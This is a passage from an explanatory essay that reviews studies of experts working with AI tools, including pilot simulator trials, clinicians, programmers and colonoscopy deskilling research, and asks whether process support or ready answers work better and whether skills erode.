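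The time spent checking AI's work can explain why some experienced workers are slower with it. Suppose a change to some software takes its maintainer 20 minutes and a newcomer 90, and either needs 25 minutes to check the AI's version. By the break-even rule for reviewing AI work, the newcomer saves 65 minutes and the maintainer loses 5. If this explanation is right, experts should start to save time as AI makes fewer mistakes and needs less checking. The ten programmers who took part in both METR studies went from a measured loss to a probable gain, which fits this explanation, although their tools also improved in many other ways. The newcomer's real saving is smaller if she misses mistakes that the maintainer would have caught.

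A third possibility is that the AI lacks knowledge that the expert has. The help-desk tool had learned from the experts' own conversations, but the AI in METR's trial knew nothing of what the maintainers had never written down. If this is the main cause, supplying the knowledge should help, and the robot engineers provide a rough test. Before their second day, Fares and Herbold gave the agent the programming manual and a set of rules. The share of its solutions that broke none of the company's coding standards rose from 2 out of 10 to 5 out of 8, but the programs hardly worked any better. A manual can supply the rules for writing code. It doesn't show the agent where the robot's arm will be when it swings round, which the engineers could see in their simulation. (They had also had eight weeks to practise, so the manual may not deserve all the credit.)

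The AI's missing knowledge and the effort of checking its work are hard to separate in practice, because an AI with less knowledge makes more mistakes for the expert to find. But the remedies differ. A company can reduce checking with automated tests, whereas if the AI lacks knowledge, someone has to write down what the experts know, or the experts have to do that part of the work themselves.

### Which of these tools were augmentation?

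Most of these studies tested the effect of access to an AI tool and let workers decide whether to use it to support their thinking or replace it. In METR's first trial, programmers used AI for augmentation when they asked how an unfamiliar library worked and then wrote the code themselves, and for automation when they had Cursor write code that they then checked and repaired. METR's average covers both uses, as well as tasks on which programmers used no AI. The robot engineers delegated even trivial changes, which is clearly automation.

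With a customer waiting, help-desk agents probably often read the tool's suggestion before deciding how to answer, which is closer to automation. Code completion is closer to augmentation, at least when the programmer already knows what the next lines should do and the tool saves her the typing.

Anthropic estimates that people using Claude Code make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and that Claude makes about 80% of the decisions about how to build it. More experienced programmers are more likely to ask an agent to explain existing code or draw up a plan, according to the trade publication LeadDev. An explanation is process support, because the programmer still has to decide what to do about the code. But a plan gives her a finished answer to the planning part of the job, so she may reason backward from it.

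None of these experiments compared an AI that produces the answer with one that only helps the worker reach it. The slowdown METR found is therefore evidence against the coding tools of early 2025, used on projects the programmers knew well. It doesn't show whether a tool designed to support their own reasoning would also have slowed them down.

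## Does helping with the reasoning work better than giving an answer?

Few experiments have compared an AI that gives an answer with one that helps a person reach it, and even fewer have done so with experts. In most of them, help with the reasoning made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, but it improved the average quality of their work only a little or not at all. It also sometimes took longer, and many people would have preferred to get the answer.

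### Three emergencies in a flight simulator

The most realistic comparison comes from aviation. Zhang and colleagues gave 32 airline pilots a tablet tool for choosing where to land when they couldn't reach their destination. The pilots worked for four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone while thinking aloud, with one of four versions of the tool (eight pilots per version):

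- The plain version had no AI. In an emergency, it showed a table of nearby airports with the runway, the weather, the flying time and the fuel left on arrival.
- The recommendation version sorted the same table by the AI's scores and recommended up to three airports. Yellow and red marks showed where an airport barely met or failed one of the AI's criteria.
- The hint version was open throughout the flight and marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, but never recommended an airport.
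- The combined version gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

All the pilots faced the same three emergencies in the same order. On a flight from Geneva to London, an engine failed. The tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. On a flight from Tenerife to Munich, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. The tool recommended Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal, and 31 of the 32 chose it, including seven of the eight without AI. The researchers had expected some resistance, because four other pilots had told them they would rather stay in Europe.

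The researchers designed the third emergency so that the tool's recommendation would be misleading. A power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But Hanover was filling up, because other flights bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land. The tool's scores did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the tool used only the information in the table, and any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room.

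| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 119 seconds |

The two pilots in the recommendation group who thought of traffic had both set the recommendations aside and come up with their own options.

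Hints could also mislead pilots. The tool marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the runway in a few words or didn't mention it, but many of those with AI found the red hard to ignore even though they thought the runway was fine. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," and looked at Hanover for that reason. Process support still involves a judgement about what deserves attention, and here that judgement was poor.

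### Why recommendations were no faster than hints

Recommendations gave a ready answer but were no faster than hints. After both the engine failure and the heart attack, all three AI versions were faster than the plain one. After the heart attack, the combined version was also 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone. After the airport closure, nobody was in a hurry, and the four versions took about equally long.

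This happened because pilots with hints had used the quiet part of the flight to work out where they would go in an emergency, so they already had a plan when the passenger fell ill. Pilots with only recommendations had been less able to prepare, so many of them started from the tool's first choice and checked for reasons against it, which used up the time the recommendation had saved.

Both versions gave pilots the same recommendation, but most pilots had already thought about Casablanca. Six of the eight used the recommendation to confirm a view they already held, which takes less time than examining an unfamiliar suggestion.

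This advantage was easy to lose. After the engine failure, the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and the aircraft had moved by then, so they had to get their bearings again. When Hamburg closed, their plans for an urgent landing were little help in choosing a convenient airport near the destination.

Thirty of the 32 pilots said that seeing so much information at a glance helped most, which even the plain table allowed. Pilots at some airlines fill in a similar table by hand. Everyone accepted the hints, but the pilots disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or asked for them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful.

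### How far to trust the pilot study

With eight pilots per group, one or two different decisions would change the result. The risk of choosing Hanover without considering traffic was six times as high with recommendations as with the plain table, but the range of uncertainty runs from slightly lower to 39 times as high. Zhang and colleagues used a one-sided test for an increase and found a 0.02 probability that chance alone would produce such a gap. A two-sided test gives 0.04. Correcting the one-sided result for the three comparisons they made would raise it to about 0.06.

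The researchers also compared each AI version only with the plain table. If recommendations and hints were equally risky, a gap at least as large as six pilots versus four would still appear by chance about 30% of the time. The study is therefore stronger evidence that recommendations can make pilots overlook something than that hints are safer.

The count also slightly overstates how well the plain table worked. Seven pilots avoided Hanover with it, but two of them preferred Berlin because it was closer and never gave traffic as a reason. If we count only the pilots who rejected Hanover because of traffic, the plain and combined versions have five each. The speed result after the heart attack is uncertain too, since the combined version could have been anywhere from 6 seconds slower to 170 seconds faster than recommendations alone.

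The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. An airline could add traffic to the formula, and the tool would then stop recommending Hanover. But a designer can't include everything that might matter, so other omissions could still lead to bad recommendations. The first emergency was meant to build the pilots' trust in the tool, which may have made them less careful by the third. That is fairly realistic, because a tool in service would usually be right. The pilots also flew alone, which is less realistic, and a second pilot might have asked about traffic.

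### Trauma teams and recommendations

A study of emergency medicine seems to contradict the pilot study. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 clinicians from six American hospital systems who treat serious injuries. The clinicians heard spoken reports on 12 patients, based on real cases at a children's hospital. After each report ended, they had 30 seconds to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or an operation on the brain or nerves.

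For some patients, a display collected the vital signs and injuries as the report went on and highlighted anything abnormal. For others, it also recommended treatments at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Clinicians made more correct decisions with a display of information and recommendations than with no display. Any improvement from displaying the information alone was too small to detect. Neither display slowed them down.

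This is weaker evidence for recommendations than it first appears, because the study found no reliable difference between showing recommendations and showing information alone. Each clinician also saw six patients with recommendations and only three with information alone, which made a benefit from recommendations easier to detect.

In addition, the recommendation always came after the whole report, when many clinicians had already made a first decision. They could use it as a check, much as the pilots with the combined tool did. Both studies may therefore support the idea that a recommendation is most useful to someone who has already thought about the problem.

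In a survey before the experiment, 17 of 19 doctors at the same hospital wanted the system to recommend a treatment. A label such as "medium risk" left one doctor wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?" But doctors worried about their legal position if they overruled a recommendation that stayed in the patient's record. In the experiment, some clinicians liked having a check on their decisions, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

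### Deciding before seeing the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an influential early test of cognitive forcing with 199 crowd workers. From photographs of meals, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time.

Some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. These are the results for picking out the right ingredient:

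| | No AI | Answer shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without AI. It hardly changed overall accuracy, so it must also have led people to miss some right answers when the AI was right.

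The cost can be estimated from the table. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, and the overall figures imply that workers got about 72% of those right when they saw the answer immediately and 67% with cognitive forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. In general, it improves accuracy only when

*e* × gain when the AI is wrong > (1 − *e*) × loss when the AI is right

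where *e* is the AI's error rate. With these figures, the break-even point is an error rate of about 21%. The AI's actual rate was 25%, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. If the AI had been wrong only 5% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered accuracy by nearly 4 points.

Clinical imaging shows a similar pattern. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared readers who saw the AI's findings immediately with readers who made their own judgement first. On the findings where the researchers expected the least disagreement, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Across all findings, the AI was right 94% of the time, so the loss affected overall accuracy more than the gain did. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others. These differences are small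 enough to be due to chance, but they fit the calculation.

The case for cognitive forcing therefore gets weaker as AI gets better, unless the remaining errors are the ones that do the most harm.

Deciding first also doesn't guarantee that people will use the advice well. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestions. Each doctor then corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses. They also sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong suggestion.

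Having doctors form their own opinion before seeing the AI's may matter less than supporters of cognitive forcing hope. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. However, the doctors working with AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

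### Evidence without a verdict

Evaluative AI gives people evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of an answer, so designers don't have to decide when to show one. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared it with recommendations and explanations in two experiments. People using evaluative AI made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they also relied slightly less on it when it was right. People who saw the AI's explanation without its answer ignored good advice more often than those using evaluative AI.

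*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a more recent experiment with 290 people online, found no difference in performance between the two designs. Miller proposed evaluative AI, so he probably hoped for a different result. But the two designs led to different kinds of mistakes. People who got recommendations needed less evidence to reach a judgement.

Accuracy can stay the same while the mistakes change. In an invented example, two radiologists each read 100 scans, half of which show a tumour. One misses 10 tumours and raises 10 false alarms. The other is readier to call something a tumour, so she misses 5 and raises 15 false alarms. Both are right 80% of the time, but their mistakes affect patients differently.

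A lower threshold might save lives in cancer screening, but a hospital should choose its threshold deliberately, and a study that reports only accuracy wouldn't show that the software had changed it. Benk and Miller found that experts were as susceptible to the shift as novices.

### Planning before the AI writes

When AI writes whole documents, the person reasons mostly about what to ask for. Microsoft researchers Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues tested a way to support that reasoning in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). They recruited 297 American workers online to write two briefs with the language model GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a client company.

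For the first brief, about half of the workers used a metacognitive scaffold. After they typed a request, it asked who would read the brief, what it should achieve and how much detail it needed. It then offered ways to analyse the problem, structure the text and deal with difficulties. The AI wrote a draft only after these steps. The other workers used an ordinary chat window, as everyone did for the second brief.

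| | Ordinary chat | Scaffold on the first brief |
|---|---|---|
| First brief: time | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |
| First brief: quality, on a scale of 1 to 4 | – | 0.09 higher |
| First brief: mental load, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Second brief: time | 10.6 minutes | 10.8 minutes |
| Second brief: quality, on a scale of 1 to 4 | – | 0.07 higher |

On the first brief, the gain was small, at 0.29 of the spread in scores, and the work took over 11 minutes longer. On the second brief, the gain was 0.21 of the spread, and the work took almost no extra time. The workers who had used the scaffold also wrote prompts with clearer goals and more explicit steps. If this improvement lasted, an employer could use the scaffold as a short lesson instead of a permanent part of the software. But the second brief followed in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement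 would last until the next week.

The gain remained after Kewenig and colleagues adjusted statistically for time. This is reassuring, because the workers might have written better briefs simply by spending longer on them, but a comparison group that spent 28 minutes with ordinary chat would have been more convincing.

The size of the gain is also uncertain because another AI model, GPT-5.4, scored the briefs. People who rated a sample of 107 found a gain of 0.44 on the first brief, nearly five times the gain in GPT-5.4's scores. But they saw the headings and layout, which the researchers had removed for GPT-5.4, and briefs written with the scaffold had more headings. The AI and human ratings agreed only moderately. The true gain could be barely noticeable or substantial.

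The participants were online workers writing for imaginary clients. Despite a bonus for the best briefs, 40% copied much of the task's wording into their prompts for the second brief. The researchers also didn't register their analysis plan in advance. Since the AI drafted the text for both groups, the experiment compares two ways of instructing an AI and doesn't test whether people write better briefs when they do more of the writing.

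### A finished analysis or one built step by step

A September 2026 experiment by Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, comes closer to the main question because two groups received the same professional framework in different ways. The researchers asked 800 people online to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation. Participants had 15 minutes to read almost 7,000 words of documents about getting food into a refugee camp whose commander controlled access, then answered questions about each side's aims, where the two sides agreed and what deal might work.

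Professional negotiators prepare for such talks by working through a standard set of questions. One group received these questions with the AI's answers already filled in. A second group started with the questions blank, and the answers filled in as each person discussed the case with the AI. A third group had an ordinary chatbot, and a fourth had only the documents and a notepad.

| | No AI | Chatbot | Finished analysis | Built step by step |
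|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of important points covered | 26.5% | 28.8% | 29.8% | 33.0% |
| Effort of preparing (1 to 7) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Sense that the work was their own (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Taken together, the two versions with a framework did slightly better than the chatbot. The step-by-step version scored 3.2 points higher than the finished analysis, but the uncertainty range just includes zero. People found the step-by-step version less effortful, perhaps because they could take in the analysis a little at a time instead of reading it all in addition to the documents.

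The step-by-step version changed what people asked the AI to do. Among those who used the assistant, 58% of people with the step-by-step version asked it to analyse the commander's interests or likely reactions, compared with 19% of those who had the finished analysis. But the step-by-step group felt no more ownership of the result. They had decided what to explore, but the AI had still written most of it. Keeping people in charge of the process may not make them feel that the work is theirs.

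The framework also had a gap similar to the missing traffic at Hanover. It didn't cover the risks of a proposed deal, and people who used it were no better at spotting those risks. Across all the AI versions, only 2.4% of messages asked the AI to check or defend a claim.

Ma and colleagues did not recruit professional negotiators, although about half of the participants had some experience or training. Without AI, more experienced participants prepared better than less experienced ones, but experience made no detectable difference with any of the AI versions. The tools may have helped beginners catch up, or experienced people may have stopped using what they knew.

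More than half of the people who entered the study are missing from the results, mostly because they didn't finish. The share who finished was 45% in the two framework groups and 55% in the chatbot group, so part of the difference in scores could reflect who gave up. An AI model marked the answers, though it used criteria that two frontline negotiators had written.

### Friction and acceptance

People often like the more effective design less. Workers with the Microsoft scaffold wrote better briefs, but they rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. Kewenig and colleagues also cite *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), in which the design that most reduced overreliance on AI-written plans was not the one people found most helpful.

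The first cognitive forcing experiment is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, but cognitive forcing did not reliably lower average ratings of trust or liking. People did find the forcing designs more complex. Forcing also helped most among people who enjoy hard thinking, so it may mainly help those who would have thought carefully anyway.

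Whether people like a tool matters because they can often switch it off. If a scaffold improves briefs by 0.09 points but two thirds of the staff skip it, the average gain falls to 0.03. An employer could make it compulsory, but staff can still click through the questions without thinking. However, how much people like a tool is a poor measure of its quality, because they notice the extra 11 minutes and seldom see the worse brief they would otherwise have written.

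Augmentation doesn't have to add friction. The pilots accepted the hints because the tool collected information from several places, which they would otherwise have had to do themselves. Cognitive forcing and scaffolds, by contrast, add a step. A designer who can support reasoning by removing a chore should try that first, since it may save users time and annoy them less.

Some people do like having to explain their reasoning. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared two AI tools for choosing investment funds. One recommended funds, while the other, ExtendAI, commented on a plan the person had written. Zhang and Reicherts report that people using ExtendAI spread their money slightly better and made fewer trades, but preferences were evenly split between the tools. Those who preferred the recommendations found them easier to act on and a better source of new ideas, since ExtendAI's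 comments stayed close to what they had already thought of.

### When a ready answer is the better design

Giving people an answer works well when they can easily check it. Zhang and Reicherts describe two studies in which people often judged recommendations well when the decision was easy, but followed them much too readily when it was hard. People most want help with hard decisions, and in those cases a recommendation needs to come with either a quick way to check it or some help with the reasoning that leads up to it.

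Giving an answer is also the better choice when the AI is rarely wrong and the person has little to add, because pausing to think would then cause more wrong answers than it prevented.

A ready answer can also work better under time pressure, but the evidence is mixed. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment in which lay people made faster decisions, with similar accuracy, when they saw the recommendation first. For the pilots, recommendations had no such advantage over hints, perhaps because they had time to prepare before the emergency, unlike a doctor seeing an injured child for the first time.

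A recommendation is most dangerous when the system is missing something important and only the person is likely to notice. This happened at Hanover and is common in expert work. Repeated use could increase the danger, since Zhang and Reicherts found that overreliance grew over time even when people used the AI only briefly in each session.

For a decision like the pilots', a sensible design would give hints during the flight and show its recommendation only after the pilot had named an airport. Some of the pilots suggested delaying the recommendation in this way. The combined version that Zhang and colleagues tested showed it as soon as the pilot reported the emergency, and three of the eight pilots still chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

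## Do skilled workers keep their skills?

Some pilots rejected Hanover because they thought of the traffic, which the tool's scores left out. A pilot who had learned to choose airports mainly from those scores might not have thought of it. Augmentation depends on people having knowledge the AI lacks, so it matters whether working with AI causes them to lose skills (deskilling) or stops them from gaining skills.

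### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in factories and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than ordinary work, because something has already gone wrong. But an operator who has spent years watching the system has had little practice. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. After a long period of watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. They also know less about what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

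People also struggle to watch a display where almost nothing happens, and can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And if the operator was given a computer because it makes better decisions than they do, they have little basis for judging which of its decisions to reject, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

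Her argument threatens any design that relies on a person to check the AI. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

*e* × (1 − *c*)

where *e* is the AI's error rate and *c* is the share of its errors that the person catches. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a doctor catches 80% of its errors, 1% of her patients get a wrong result. If she loses some of her skill and catches only half, 2.5% do, although the AI is as good as before.

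The damage can take years to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills that later generations wouldn't have. Suppose a hospital replaces a tenth of its original doctors each year with newcomers who trained with AI and catch 50% of the AI's errors, while the original doctors catch 80%. The average catch rate falls by only 3 points in the first year, which nobody is likely to notice. After five years it is 65%, and 75% more errors get through than at the start.

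### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling among experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

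In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
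| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall seen in procedures without AI could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before they started using it, although that difference could be chance. Someone who saw only the last two rows would instead conclude that AI helped them find more. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI in the same way, if the doctors in them have come to depend on it and do worse without it.

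The last row is also a reason to doubt that deskilling explains the whole fall, since something else may have lowered detection in all the later procedures. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in a comment republished by Science Media Centre España (2025) that doctors with a busier schedule may have had less time or been more tired. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this.

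The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways nobody recorded. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would happen if their earlier results were partly luck. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI. Doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy in both periods.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

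| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced group. Neither group's results after AI differed reliably from its results before. (The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappeared once the researchers took account of which doctor did each procedure, since some of them did very few in the last period.)

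This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. The uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively when the software is off, then recover after working without it for a while. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary for this reason. If so, it was more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, though a missed adenoma would be just as dangerous for the patient.

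A third study followed 53 doctors over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in procedures without AI, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, which could hide some harm from AI. In October 2026 Sánchez described the Polish result as a signal for further research. That seems right, because the later studies make lasting deskilling look less likely but don't rule it out.

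### Never gaining the skill

The Polish doctors had decades of practice before they started using AI. Someone who learns with AI from the start may never acquire the skill, in which case a few weeks without AI won't restore it.

Experienced people face this risk whenever they have to learn something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that used Trio, a code library that lets a program do several things at once. Most had at least four years' coding experience, but none had used Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

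The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap appeared at every level of coding experience and was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. Anthropic, which supported the research and sells AI for coding, reports that the AI group finished about two minutes sooner, though the difference could be due to chance.

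The programmers without AI probably learned more because they made more mistakes. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Several of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so the programmers had to learn how it works to fix them.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| What the programmer did | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
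| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly find and fix faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as the people without AI, and took little longer than those who delegated everything. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, and the better ones may have chosen to ask about concepts. The groups are also very small, and the 86% comes from two people, so it justifies little more than running another experiment.

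The programmers earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could. In their own jobs, they might have tried harder to learn a library they would need again. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. Some people in the AI group realised they had missed something, and said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

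In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. METR had a similar problem with programmers who refused to work without AI.

AI can also help beginners gain a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own, although the study covered only six doctors and used old records.

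### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys can cover more of people's ordinary work than short experiments like these. In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers about times they had used generative AI in their jobs. The workers often reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

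This survey didn't test anyone's critical thinking, although people often cite it as evidence that AI weakens it. Someone who trusts AI may mostly give it easy tasks, which need less thought. Someone with little confidence in her own judgement may have thought less critically before she used AI. People can also misjudge what AI does for them, as the programmers in METR's study did when they believed it had saved them time.

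Even if the reports are accurate, putting in less effort isn't always a loss. Tankelevitch and colleagues ask when "lazy" becomes "resource reallocation". For example, a lawyer who spends less effort formatting a contract and more on its terms has lost nothing important.

The survey is still useful for deciding where to look for harm. If workers who trust AI more tend to check its work less, an employer could put a few known errors into that work and see whether the workers who trust it most miss more of them.

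### When good results hide a loss

Employers usually see what people produce with AI but seldom what they could do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap", because existing data show how people use the skills they have much better than whether they are forming new ones. The paper argues that these data would be slow to show if AI were eroding learning, but it doesn't claim that this has already happened on a large scale.

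An experiment with logic puzzles shows how good results can mislead. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 crowd workers use a set of clues to put six objects in order. The workers did this first without AI, then with AI help available to most of them, and then without it again. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and lowered the worker's score by a fraction of a point.

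The researchers predicted people's results in the last stage from their results in the middle stage. People who had asked for help got 0.22 fewer correct objects a minute than predicted, while those who had not asked got 0.15 more. An employer who promoted people for their results with AI would misjudge their abilities in the same way.

People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help tended to learn more. How often they asked did not predict how much they learned, once the researchers accounted for starting ability and independent effort. More motivated people may both try for longer and learn more, so this doesn't prove that making everyone wait would help.

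The closest thing to long-term field evidence comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where people practise and compete with no enforced limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records looked more like those of someone relying on AI improved more slowly. Users who had reached elite contests showed no such pattern. Among newer users who reached the university championship, where AI is banned, those whose practice had shifted most towards apparent reliance on AI tended to do better.

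The paper's explanation is that some people use AI to replace practice and others use it to get more out of practice, and that contests without AI admit mainly the second group. This is plausible, but the elite users are by definition people who learned well, so their success doesn't show that AI helped them. An employer could likewise test staff occasionally without AI.

There is less evidence from ordinary offices. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wiles and colleagues in which AI allowed consultants without technical training to do data science, but they couldn't continue once they lost access to the AI. They hadn't lost a skill, because they had never learned to do the work without AI.

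### Does augmentation protect skill?

Most of the evidence compares people who have AI with people who don't, so it can't test the common assumption among supporters of augmentation that augmentation protects skill and automation erodes it.

The colonoscopy software may also be evidence against the claim. Like the marking tool for mammograms, it is augmentation by design. If it did deskill the Polish doctors, the most famous case of deskilling by AI came from a tool that supported their thinking. The doctors got worse at noticing growths, which is the step the software did for them.

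A chess experiment comes closest to a proper test. INSEAD Knowledge reports that researchers gave more than 200 chess-club students 12 weeks of training and randomly assigned them to one of two versions of an AI tutor. Poulidis explains in *AI-Enabled Chess Training* that both versions gave automatic alerts, but one also let students ask for help that revealed the solution. The students who could ask for solutions improved by 30% and the others by 64%, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

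Glessmer (2026) notes that students who could ask for solutions also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer would alone have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%, so the rest of the difference probably came from learning less in each game. The more motivated students lost much less. When asked what kind of training they would prefer in future, 40% of those who had been able to ask for solutions chose "no tips", the most popular option in that group.

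This result supports augmentation, since answers on request did harm that alerts alone did not. But the participants were still learning the game, so the result is about gaining a skill and doesn't show whether a grandmaster would lose one.

Other results suggest that AI can help people learn. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, had people practise writing cover letters with or without AI. Those who practised with AI put in less effort but improved more. In a second experiment, people who only saw a letter written by AI, and couldn't edit it, did as well as those who had practised with the tool. The AI wrote the whole letter, which is automation, and people still learned from it as they might from any good example.

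The Microsoft scaffold for writing briefs is weaker evidence, because the small gain that remained after its removal was in the same session.

People will probably lose, or never gain, skill in whichever step the AI does for them, unless they later study how it did it. Augmentation leaves more steps to the person, so it should usually protect more skill, though not all of it. A doctor who always sees SepsisLab's ranking of useful tests may get worse at choosing tests, even if she still makes every diagnosis herself.

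Bainbridge had a similar worry about well-designed displays. People remember information better when they have had to work out what it means, so operators might learn less from a display they can take in without thinking. This was speculation, but it applies directly to process support, which spares experts some of that work. The hints given to the pilots may have made them better prepared during the experiment but less practised at preparing by themselves a few years later, though nobody has yet followed experts for long enough to find out.

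### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Few passengers mind if their driver hasn't memorised London's streets, as long as the map works. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because a web search or an AI can easily correct syntax mistakes.

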